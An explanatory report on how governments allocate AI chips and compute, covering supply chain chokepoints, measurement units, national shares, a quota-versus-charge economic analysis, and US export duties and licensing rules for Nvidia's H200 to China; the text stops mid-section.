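# How governments allocate and reallocate AI chips and computing capacity

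## What is being allocated and how it is measured

Advanced AI systems run on specialised processors. A handful of companies design these chips, and one company in Taiwan makes almost all of them. Governments increasingly decide who gets them. They license exports, approve or block imports, give out time on publicly funded computers, order suppliers to serve one customer ahead of another, control connections to the electricity grid, and tax or subsidise buyers. In November 2026 the United States also restricted the renting of chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies could use hardware that they could not legally import.

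Decisions about allocating AI chips matter because the chips are scarce. Leaders at most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. The chips supply what the industry calls compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models. Compute can be counted in chips, arithmetic operations or hours of chip time, and the answer depends heavily on the unit chosen.

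### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and using it means multiplying grids of those numbers together. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands in parallel. AI chips are also called accelerators, or GPUs, after the graphics processors from which the most common type descends. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the special units that Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, added in 2017. In one tick of the chip's clock, the original version of the unit multiplied two four-by-four grids and added a third, which takes 64 multiplications, each with an addition.

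The arithmetic units need nearby memory to supply them with data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive type that sits in the same package as the processor. A large model often still does not fit in one chip's memory. Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, takes up 140 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80, so the operator has to split the model across two linked chips (sgopaluni, *Not all "AI Chips" do the same thing*).

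Training needs far more linking than that. To train a model, developers run huge amounts of data through it and adjust its numbers after each batch, and thousands of chips must keep exchanging their results for weeks. About 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, about 33% from longer runs and about 27% from better chips, according to an estimate cited in IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Running a finished model, called inference, occupies a few chips briefly for each request. The requests never stop, but an operator can spread them over many sites. A government that denies a developer one big cluster therefore obstructs training more than inference. The distinction matters because both uses are large. At OpenAI, research and training took roughly half of the company's compute in 2025 and inference the other half, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users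 explorer* (2026).

### From design to rental, and who can refuse

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their chip designs to TSMC, a foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs) with most of its plants in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest features onto silicon, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into a finished package. Huawei, the main Chinese designer, uses a separate manufacturing chain because US export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

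Server makers then build the packages into machines. A data-centre operator installs the machines, secures electricity for them, and either uses them or rents them to customers over a network. At every stage, someone can refuse to let the process continue.

| Stage | Who does the work | Who can say yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei in China | The US government, over what the American designers export |
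| Lithography machines | ASML | The Dutch and US governments, through export controls on equipment |
| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC; for Huawei, the Chinese foundry SMIC | Taiwan as host; the United States, through rules on whom TSMC may serve |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | The United States and allied governments, over sales to China |
| Sale across a border | Chip designers and server makers | The exporter's licensing agency (in the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS) and the importing state (in China, by press reports, the National Development and Reform Commission, or NDRC) |
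| Data centre and electricity | Cloud companies and developers | Planning authorities and grid operators |
| Rental | Cloud companies | The cloud company; since November 2026 also the United States, for Chinese customers abroad |

A country can host a stage of the AI supply chain without controlling it. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) separate the positions a country holds through firms headquartered there from those it holds through production on its territory. Switzerland holds nine positions through its firms and one through its territory, while Vietnam holds one through its firms and four through its territory. They write that neither link by itself establishes government control. For example, almost every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan, but the US government, whose laws apply to the chips' designers, makes most of the decisions about which countries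 may receive them.

Before a chip can be exported to China, US reviewing agencies must judge whether the order would take supply away from American customers, and must refuse the export if it would, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. This test exists only because chips are in short supply, and it would block no exports if they were plentiful.

Memory is probably the tightest stage of production. Epoch AI calls HBM perhaps the most binding constraint, and quotes a Micron executive who had not seen such a mismatch between demand and supply in 25 years. Both statements date from late 2025, but Epoch AI kept them when it updated its overview on 18 November 2026. That is some evidence that little has changed, though a new measurement would be better evidence. China seems to have the same problem. In *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a commentary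 that relies on Epoch AI's work, Heffernan also identifies HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production.

Electricity limits where chips can run rather than how many exist. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace finds that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are growing constraints in the United States, and Heffernan cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short by 2028. China appears to run short of chips before electricity. Heffernan roughly estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 could use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, controlling electricity permits gives a government strong influence over computing in the US but little in China.

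### Units of account

The stock of compute is the capacity already installed, and the flow is the capacity added each quarter or year. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the flow has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. His colleague Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, a period that includes a surge of sales in 2023. If the flow keeps growing at its present rate, the stock's growth should slow towards a factor of 2.5 a year, because a stock cannot grow faster than the additions to it indefinitely.

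At these rates, a state that controls only the flow of new chips soon controls most of the stock. Suppose a country holds 10% of the world's compute and receives no new chips for a year. It keeps the compute it had, but the world total grows 2.5 to 3.3 times, so its share falls to 3 or 4%.

To add up different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These totals are based on sales, so they can include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia records revenue when the hardware reaches its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation in a data centre can take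 weeks or months more.

American export law uses a different unit, total processing performance (TPP), and sets its licence thresholds partly in terms of it. TPP describes a single chip:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length accounts for the fact that halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. At 8 bits the H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, and 1,980 × 8 is also roughly 15,800, so a designer gains nothing by quoting a different format. The 989 figure is the "dense" rate. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in the grid are zeros and the chip can skip them.

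Both units measure only peak arithmetic performance, a simplification that is getting worse because arithmetic has improved much faster than memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor) took more than three years to double. Bandwidth often matters most for inference, or running trained models. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100, but it is better for running models because its memory is larger and faster.

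Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks step by step with a great deal of text already in memory. The index accounts for memory size, bandwidth and the links between chips. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that world capacity on this index grew 4.6 times between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6 times. The average unit of peak arithmetic could therefore serve about three-quarters more agent requests at the end of the year than at the start, an increase that a quota in H100-equivalents or TPP would not have captured.

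The gap between individual chips can be even wider. A Russian trade-press account of the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives Nvidia's GB300 eight times the inference capacity of an H200, but a much smaller lead in peak operations. The index is also a model, however, and it ignores software. When Epoch AI checked it against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput. Software probably matters most in comparisons with Huawei's chips, whose rated speeds may not reflect their performance in practice, according to Epoch AI. Neither unit accounts for utilisation, the share of a chip's capacity that its operator uses, so a chip sitting in a warehouse counts in full.

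### Four different acts

"Allocating compute" can mean several things that work on different quantities and call for different powers.

Governments can use export licences and import approvals to decide who receives new chips. This requires control over a border or a supplier, and it does not affect existing machines.

Allocating time means sharing out hours on chips that somebody already owns, as public computing programmes do for researchers. The owner keeps the chips, and when one user's hours run out, the capacity is free for the next.

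Restricting use leaves the chips with their owner but bars certain customers or purposes. The November 2026 rental rules are an example. Chris Miller, in *The chip war's next battleground*, reports that shares in Chinese AI companies slumped when Washington cut China's access to overseas data centres, although no chips had moved. Such a rule is harder to enforce than a border control because the government has to know who is using the chips remotely.

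Reassigning capacity means moving it from one holder to another. Companies do this by contract. SpaceX, for example, built large data centres for its own AI models and now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google. A government reassigning capacity without the owner's consent would need compulsory powers and would interrupt work already under way.

### Who has the world's compute

Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the most recent estimate by country (27 October 2026), puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips it makes itself. The method relies on customs records, which work well here because nearly all advanced chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share is rising and reached 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report gives China about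 18% of the chips by number, nearly double its share of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

A very different figure circulates in China. Li (2026), in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, quotes Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who says China has 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%. He is probably counting all computing, not only AI chips, which would explain much of the gap. Western data may also miss some Chinese capacity. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the figures for large Chinese clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

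China's share of AI compute is smaller when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, and Google alone owned about a quarter, equivalent to about 5 million H100s. The Chinese figure excludes capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world stock, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Including them would raise China's share to about 8%, with a range of 6 to 13%, and at the high end smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

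The location and ownership of chips don't show who uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of their hardware. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is 1.7 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.2 million. Its estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.6 million, but the interval runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so DeepMind could easily have had more than OpenAI. Anthropic had about 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. Together the five had around 6 million, perhaps 30% of a world stock that Google's holding implies was near 20 million. Most AI compute was therefore used for something other than frontier development. A government that wanted to find the compute used for frontier development would have to look at cloud companies' rental contracts, because chip sales records mostly list the companies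 that rent the chips out.

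## Rationing by quantity and rationing by price

When buyers want more chips than makers can supply, a government can ration by quantity, using quotas, volume limits in licences and import approvals to fix how many chips each buyer gets. It can also ration by price, using duties, auctions and subsidies to change what a chip costs and letting buyers decide how many to take. American policy on selling Nvidia's H200 to China has combined the two since January 2026, with a ceiling on volume and a 25% charge.

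### Two buyers and 100,000 chips

In an invented example, 100,000 chips are for sale and two companies, A and B, want them. Each company puts its first chips to their most valuable uses, so each extra chip is worth less to it than the one before. In thousands of dollars, an extra chip is worth 60 − 0.5a to A and 40 − 0.5b to B, where a and b are the numbers of chips they hold, in thousands.

In an open market, the price settles at $25,000, where the two companies together want exactly 100,000 chips. A buys 70,000, because 60 − 0.5 × 70 = 25, and B buys 30,000, because 40 − 0.5 × 30 = 25. Each company values its last chip at $25,000, so moving chips between them would not increase their total value.

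Now suppose a government gives each company 50,000 chips. A's last chip is worth $35,000 to it and B's is worth $15,000, so moving one chip from B to A would add $20,000 of value. The gain from each further move shrinks steadily and reaches zero once 20,000 chips have moved. The average gain is $10,000 a chip, so the equal quota loses 20,000 × $10,000, or $200 million.

The government could get the same equal split with a charge. Suppose it wants to hold A to 50,000 chips because A belongs to a rival state. If it charges A $20,000 per chip, the market price falls to $15,000, A pays $35,000 per chip including the charge, and each company chooses to buy 50,000.

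| Rule | Chips for A | Chips for B | Total value to A and B, before payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market at $25,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | $3.95 billion |
| Equal quota | 50,000 | 50,000 | $3.75 billion |
| Equal quota with free resale | 70,000 | 30,000 | $3.95 billion |
| 25% charge on A's purchases | 64,400 | 35,600 | $3.93 billion |
| $20,000 charge on each of A's chips | 50,000 | 50,000 | $3.75 billion |

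A 25% charge moves only about 5,600 chips. The charge has to reach 133% of the $15,000 price to move as many chips as the quota does.

The example measures value by what a buyer would pay. A university may have an excellent use for chips but no money to buy them, which is one reason governments give researchers computing vouchers or subsidised rates.

### Resale, auctions and the scarcity gain

Resale would recover the $200 million. If B paid $15,000 each for its 50,000 chips, it could keep 30,000 and sell 20,000 to A for $25,000 each. B would receive $500 million for chips worth $400 million to it, gaining $100 million only because it qualified for the quota. A would gain the other $100 million.

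Resale may be acceptable if the quota is meant to ensure fairness. But if it is meant to keep A below 50,000 chips for security reasons, resale defeats that purpose, because A ends up with 70,000. Renting has the same effect, since B can keep its chips and sell A the use of them.

*Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, an economics paper on pollution permits, makes this point more generally. Fixed quotas can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes, and tradable quotas are never the best choice when the benefits of controlling each good are independent. Even two identical H200s are not substitutes to an exporting government if one is in a rival's military laboratory and the other is in an ally's hospital.

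Any limit on A also creates a gain for somebody. At 50,000 chips each, A would pay $20,000 more than B for one extra chip. Over A's 50,000 chips, that gap comes to $1 billion. If the government uses a charge, it collects the $1 billion. If it uses a quota and every buyer pays $15,000, A keeps the $1 billion. If it uses a quota and the seller can set a separate price for A, the seller can charge A $35,000 and keep the $1 billion. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% of revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to its quarterly report. That suggests the seller keeps much of the scarcity gain in practice, although a good product can also earn a high margin without a quota.

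An auction lets a government keep the gain and still fix the quantity. The government would sell permits for 50,000 chips, and companies in A's country would bid up to $20,000 for each. The government keeps the gain only if the bidders compete. If A is a single company, or if a ministry coordinates purchases for several, A can bid almost nothing and still win every permit. China might be able to do this, because its planning agency reportedly approves each purchase of H200s. Opening the auction to everyone would restore competition, but then A could outbid B and take 70,000 chips again.

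Free quotas also give companies a reason to lobby. A company that expects to gain $1 billion from an allocation would rationally spend much of that on lawyers, lobbyists and political favours, none of which produces chips. The decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. That may be right, but Nvidia also stood to earn a great deal from the sales.

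Charges attract lobbying too, because companies can ask for lower rates and exemptions. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman thought that prices set by an executive agency would be more flexible than quantities set by a legislature, but more easily influenced by special interests. The executive branch controls both the licences and the duty for the H200, so a company can lobby the same administration over both.

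### Weitzman's result

In the two-buyer example, a quota of 50,000 and a charge of $20,000 are interchangeable because the government knows exactly what chips are worth to A and B. Weitzman showed that this equivalence holds generally under full information, and that any purely economic advantage of one method must come from uncertainty. If the government misjudges A's demand, a quota fixes the number of chips but leaves their marginal value uncertain, while a charge does the reverse.

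Weitzman wrote his model for goods that society wants more of, so he treated pollution control as the production of clean air. For chips, the equivalent good is restraint: the number of chips that the government withholds from A. The benefit of restraint is the harm it avoids, and its cost is the value that A would have got from the chips. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a charge over a quota is then:

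Δ ≈ σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

- Δ is the expected advantage of the charge, in money. If it is negative, the quota is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which here means what one more chip is worth to A.
- C″ is the slope of marginal cost: how fast the loss per chip rises as the government withholds more chips.
- B″ is the slope of marginal benefit: how fast the harm avoided per chip changes as the government withholds more. It is negative, because the government withholds the most dangerous chips first.

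Since σ² and C″² are positive, the sign of Δ depends only on B″ + C″. The quota is better when marginal harm changes faster than marginal value, and the charge is better when it changes more slowly. More uncertainty about A's demand increases the loss from choosing the wrong method but does not change which method is right.

Suppose that chips are freely available at $15,000, so that the government has only A to consider. The government expects an extra chip to be worth 60 − 0.5a to A, but the true value is equally likely to be $10,000 higher or $10,000 lower. The harm from A's 50,000th chip is $20,000, so a quota of 50,000 and a charge of $20,000 both look right in advance. A takes 50,000 chips under the quota whether its demand is high or low, but under the charge it takes 70,000 if demand is high and 30,000 if demand is low.

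If the harm per chip rises by only $100 per additional thousand chips, this flexibility is useful, and the charge does better by $80 million on average. If it rises by $1,000 per additional thousand, the extra 20,000 chips do a lot of damage when demand is high, and the quota does better by $100 million. In the formula, σ² is 100, C″ is 0.5, and B″ is −0.1 in the first case and −1 in the second. The two methods do equally well when the harm per chip rises by $500 per additional thousand chips, which is the rate at which A's own valuation falls.

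Weitzman's formula assumes that errors about cost are unrelated to errors about benefit. In a footnote he adds that quotas gain an advantage when cost and benefit tend to turn out high together. This seems likely for AI chips. A discovery that makes chips more valuable to a rival's developers could also make the systems they build more dangerous, and under a fixed charge the rival would buy more chips.

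### How well chips fit the model

Weitzman's examples of steeply changing benefits include a level of defence that just neutralises an opponent's offence. Chips could be similar if a rival needs a certain number in one cluster to train a frontier model. The harm would then rise sharply around that number, and a quota just below it would be much safer than a charge. For inference, each additional chip lets a rival serve somewhat more requests, so the harm probably rises more evenly. The case for a quota therefore depends partly on whether a government fears that a rival will train a new model or that it will use its existing models more widely.

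Economists usually favour charges for carbon dioxide, for a reason that does not apply to chips. In *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (2018), Weitzman explains that the emissions of a five- or ten-year regulatory period are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere. Somewhat higher or lower emissions hardly change the damage per tonne, so the benefit curve is nearly flat. By contrast, one year's additions to the world's stock of AI compute make up 60 to 70% of that stock by the end of the year, so a mistake in a single year's additions can matter a great deal.

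Weitzman also found that charges become more attractive when there are many producers with independent costs, because a uniform price sorts them automatically. A charge on chips would similarly let the buyers with the best uses outbid the others without the government having to know who they are. But Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that the United States had cleared only ten Chinese companies to buy H200s. Many of them want chips for similar purposes, so their demand probably rises and falls together, which makes the advantage of sorting smaller.

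A more basic problem is that some buyers may ignore the price. A company with a commercial budget buys fewer chips when they cost more, but a ministry or a state-funded company may pay whatever is charged. If A wanted 70,000 chips at any price, a charge of $20,000 per chip would raise $1.4 billion and withhold no chips. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department has linked several approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, to the Chinese military. These are also commercial companies, so they probably respond to price to some extent. But the government can't count on that, and it would be unwise to rely on price to limit purchases by military users.

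Weitzman's planner also counts the buyer's gains as gains to society. An exporting government may give a rival's gains no weight, or count them as part of the harm. Withholding chips then costs only the exporter's lost profit and whatever market its competitors take over. The formula still works with these costs in place of the buyer's, but the government would have to estimate them separately because A's demand curve doesn't measure them.

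China rations the same chips domestically. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) studied jurisdictions that control pollution and respond strategically to one another, and found that each should still apply the original test to its own costs and benefits, as long as their uncertainties are independent. This gives some support to using the test internationally, but the United States and China aren't trying to reduce a common pollutant, and each may regard the other's goal as the harm.

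Governments can combine the two methods. Weitzman pointed out in a 2018 paper that a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on quantity must do better than either a pure price or a pure quota, because both are special cases of the combination. He credits the idea to Roberts and Spence, who published it in 1976. The American H200 policy has roughly this form, combining a charge with a ceiling on quantity. But the combination has its theoretical advantage only if the charge is high enough to affect what buyers do.

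### The 15% share of H20 sales

The United States began with a private deal in August 2025. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chip sales to China in exchange for export licences, as the Associated Press reported in *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). President Trump had first asked for 20%, according to Lichtenberg (2025). Nvidia's chip was the H20, which Trump called "obsolete".

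The US Constitution forbids Congress to tax goods exported from any state, and legal experts warned that the arrangement might violate this rule, according to Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue*. The companies' agreement to pay is a weak defence if they could not get a licence otherwise, because a payment required for export looks very much like a tax. The government may have a better defence for chips that go directly to China from Taiwan, where TSMC makes them, because those chips are never exported from an American state.

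Critics also objected that export controls should be based on national security, not revenue, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia, AMD To Hand Over 15% Of China AI Chip Revenue*. The article cites a Bernstein estimate that the revenue share could cut the gross margin on these chips by 5 to 15 percentage points. Nvidia and AMD would bear the whole charge at 15 points, and would presumably pass some of it on to Chinese buyers at the lower figures.

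In late August 2025 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the government had not published a regulation to put the requirement into effect (Fortune, 2025). Little money was at stake. Nvidia went on to sell only about $60 million of H20s under the licences it received that month, and 15% of that would be $9 million.

### The 25% duty on the H200

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%. This time the administration used an import duty, which Trump imposed on 14 January 2026 in Proclamation 11002, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). Its legal basis is section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security.

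A US import duty on chips made in Taiwan and sold in China would normally raise nothing, because the chips would never enter the United States. But the export licence requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips before they go to China, according to HotHardware's *Trump Outlines 25% Tariff On Advanced AMD And NVIDIA AI Chips*, which cites Reuters. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the country, where they incur the 25% duty. Importers can often reclaim a duty when they re-export the goods, a refund known as drawback, but the proclamation rules this out.

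The exemptions spare nearly everyone else. The duty does not apply to chips for:

- data centres in the United States
- repairs, replacements, and research and development in the United States
- startups
- consumer and civil industrial uses outside data centres
- the American public sector
- any other use that the commerce secretary decides will strengthen the American supply chain or domestic manufacturing

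The chips still subject to the duty are mostly on their way to another country. The law firm White & Case, in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, describes the duty as covering semiconductors not intended for use in the United States.

HotHardware expects the import duty to face less legal scrutiny than a direct cut of export sales. That seems right about the duty's form, because the Constitution allows taxes on imports. But a challenger could use the government's own descriptions to argue that the duty is in substance an export tax. According to Finance News Network's *US Imposes Tariff on Semiconductor Imports*, Trump said that the United States would be "making 25 per cent of the sale", and the White House staff secretary, Will Scharf, said that the duty would apply to chips "transshipped through the United States". Routing the chips through the United States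 might even strengthen the argument, since a chip that leaves an American laboratory for China is exported from a state.

The government does not appear to have published how much it has collected, but Nvidia's sales give a rough ceiling. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper series, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. In the previous quarter, these sales were under 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. A 25% duty on the full price of all these chips would have come to about $820 million over the two quarters. The actual duty on these sales was probably lower, because not all the chips were H200s and the value declared at customs can be lower than the final price. Any payments by AMD would be extra.

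Financial Express, again citing Reuters, reports a much larger number, with about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. If Nvidia had sold all of these in the two quarters, its revenue would have been at most about $5,500 a chip, which is implausibly low. Some of the chips may have belonged to sellers or buyers outside the licensing programme, or the count may be wrong, so the figure is not a sound basis for estimating the duty.

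### Does the charge ration chips?

Judging by the licence figures, the 25% charge has done very little rationing. Huamani and Rugaber, citing a congressional committee's findings, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, from applications for more than 3.4 million. Trump had announced the charge months earlier, so the applicants probably took it into account, but they still asked for nearly four times as many chips as the department approved. If the charge had been the main limit, the companies would have applied for fewer chips.

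The 3.4 million may overstate real demand, because a company that expects the government to cut its request has good reason to ask for too much. Weitzman noted that under both methods, companies have an incentive to distort what they tell the planner before a rule takes effect. But the approved number would have matched real demand only if applications had been inflated almost fourfold.

Deliveries ran far below even the approved number. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent began in August, but China limited them, and each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import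 licenses*). In November Nvidia stopped shipping, although it still had approvals left. Kress gave no reason, but an analyst quoted by CBS News thought that Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators about compliance. At each stage, Washington, Beijing or Nvidia decided to limit the quantity.

If governments lifted these limits, a 25% charge could shift some chips from Chinese to American customers, because either Chinese buyers would pay more than American ones or Nvidia would earn less on sales to China. In the two-buyer example, the charge moves 5,600 of 100,000 chips. Nvidia could also absorb the charge and keep selling to China. At its average gross margin of 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to supply, so a $25 charge would still leave Nvidia $50.

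For now the duty mainly raises revenue, which gives the government a financial interest in approving more exports. If the Commerce Department had approved all 3.4 million chips, and the companies had bought them at the same price, the duty would have raised almost four times as much as on the 879,868. This interest conflicts with the purpose of a security quota, which is to limit sales.

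## How the United States divides chip exports among countries and companies

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on AI chip exports one order at a time, and the total for each country or company is the sum of those decisions. The United States publishes no table of how many chips each may buy.

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS also applies it to chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, on the ground that TSMC uses American technology. The act permits controls on goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and controls that significantly further American foreign policy. The foreign-policy purpose is broad enough to let the government bargain over controls.

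### One application from start to finish

Mathur reports in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that by May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 Nvidia chips to Tencent, a Chinese internet company. The first step in an application like this is to classify the chip. A data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, so the H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, needs one.

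The controls also depend on the chips' destination. China belongs to a group of arms-embargoed countries that the regulations call D:5. A company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries counts as belonging there, even if it takes delivery elsewhere. Tencent therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore.

Nvidia has to attach a purchase order when it applies for a licence to export AI chips, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. This should only weakly discourage companies from asking for chips they don't want, because the order can be conditional on getting the licence.

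*Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments*, a section of the export regulations issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires the bureau to examine the item, its intended use, the reliability of every party and any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review any application. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to a committee chaired by the Commerce Department. A department that loses there can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president.

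The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Procedures for processing license applications* sets a limit of 90 calendar days for the license review, but some time doesn't count, such as time the bureau spends waiting for information from the exporter. Nvidia says that the review and licensing of its H200 sales took more than half a year, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Applications to export to China were also slow before the H200, taking about 77 days on average in fiscal year 2022, compared with 40 for all applications, as Shepardson reported.

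The reviewers apply one of two policies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they judge the application against stated conditions. BIS can then approve the application (usually with further conditions), deny it, or return it without action, which leaves the exporter with neither a licence nor a formal refusal.

An approval allows Nvidia to ship chips but does not require it to. According to VnExpress, BIS said in 2023 that licences generally last four years and that exporters leave many partly unused.

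### The rule of 15 January 2026

Applications to sell H200s to China used to face a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved them to case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

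BIS seems to have set these limits to fit two chips, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's equivalent, the MI325X. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 and a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1% below the TPP limit. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips exceed both limits. The timing also suggests this, since the rule followed President Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

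The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Direct shipments from Taiwan to China and sales to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still face a presumption of denial. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that this restriction, like the laboratory test, allows the 25% duty to be charged on chips made abroad.

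To qualify, the exporter must also certify that it meets a list of conditions. The most direct limit on volume is that, for each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. American shipments are counted from the product's commercial launch to the date of the licence application. Because both totals are for the same chip, the exporter may ship at most one chip to China and Macau for every two sold for use in the United States.

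Suppose that Nvidia has shipped 1 million H200s to American customers when it applies to export more to China. The ceiling for all Chinese buyers together is 500,000. If Nvidia has already sent 350,000 to China, it can apply for 150,000 more. If American customers then buy another 200,000 H200s, the ceiling rises by 100,000. If they instead switch to newer chips and buy no more H200s, the ceiling stays at 500,000.

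China's allowance for a chip therefore depends on how well that chip has sold in the United States. A chip has to sell well there before it can go to China in volume, and this delay probably suits the United States. A chip designed only for China would have a cap of zero because it would have no American sales. But the cap doesn't depend on what China would do with the chips or how many it already has. It can also be very high for an older chip that sold well, which is the kind the rule covers.

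The exporter must also show that sales to China won't delay any existing or new order from an American customer. This condition covers all of the exporter's advanced chips, so a late Blackwell delivery in Texas could in principle block an H200 sale to a customer in Beijing. A strict reading would stop nearly all exports to China while chips are scarce. But the rule allows for "normal lead times", which may include waits of many months if every customer faces them.

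A related condition bars the exporter from diverting foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. An exporter can easily meet this condition with H200s already in a warehouse. It is harder to meet with newly made H200s, because they and Blackwell chips come from closely related TSMC processes. The condition does not mention high-bandwidth memory, though memory is probably scarcer than foundry capacity. If an exporter used scarce memory on chips for China, only the condition on delays would apply.

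The remaining conditions concern the chips' performance and their users:

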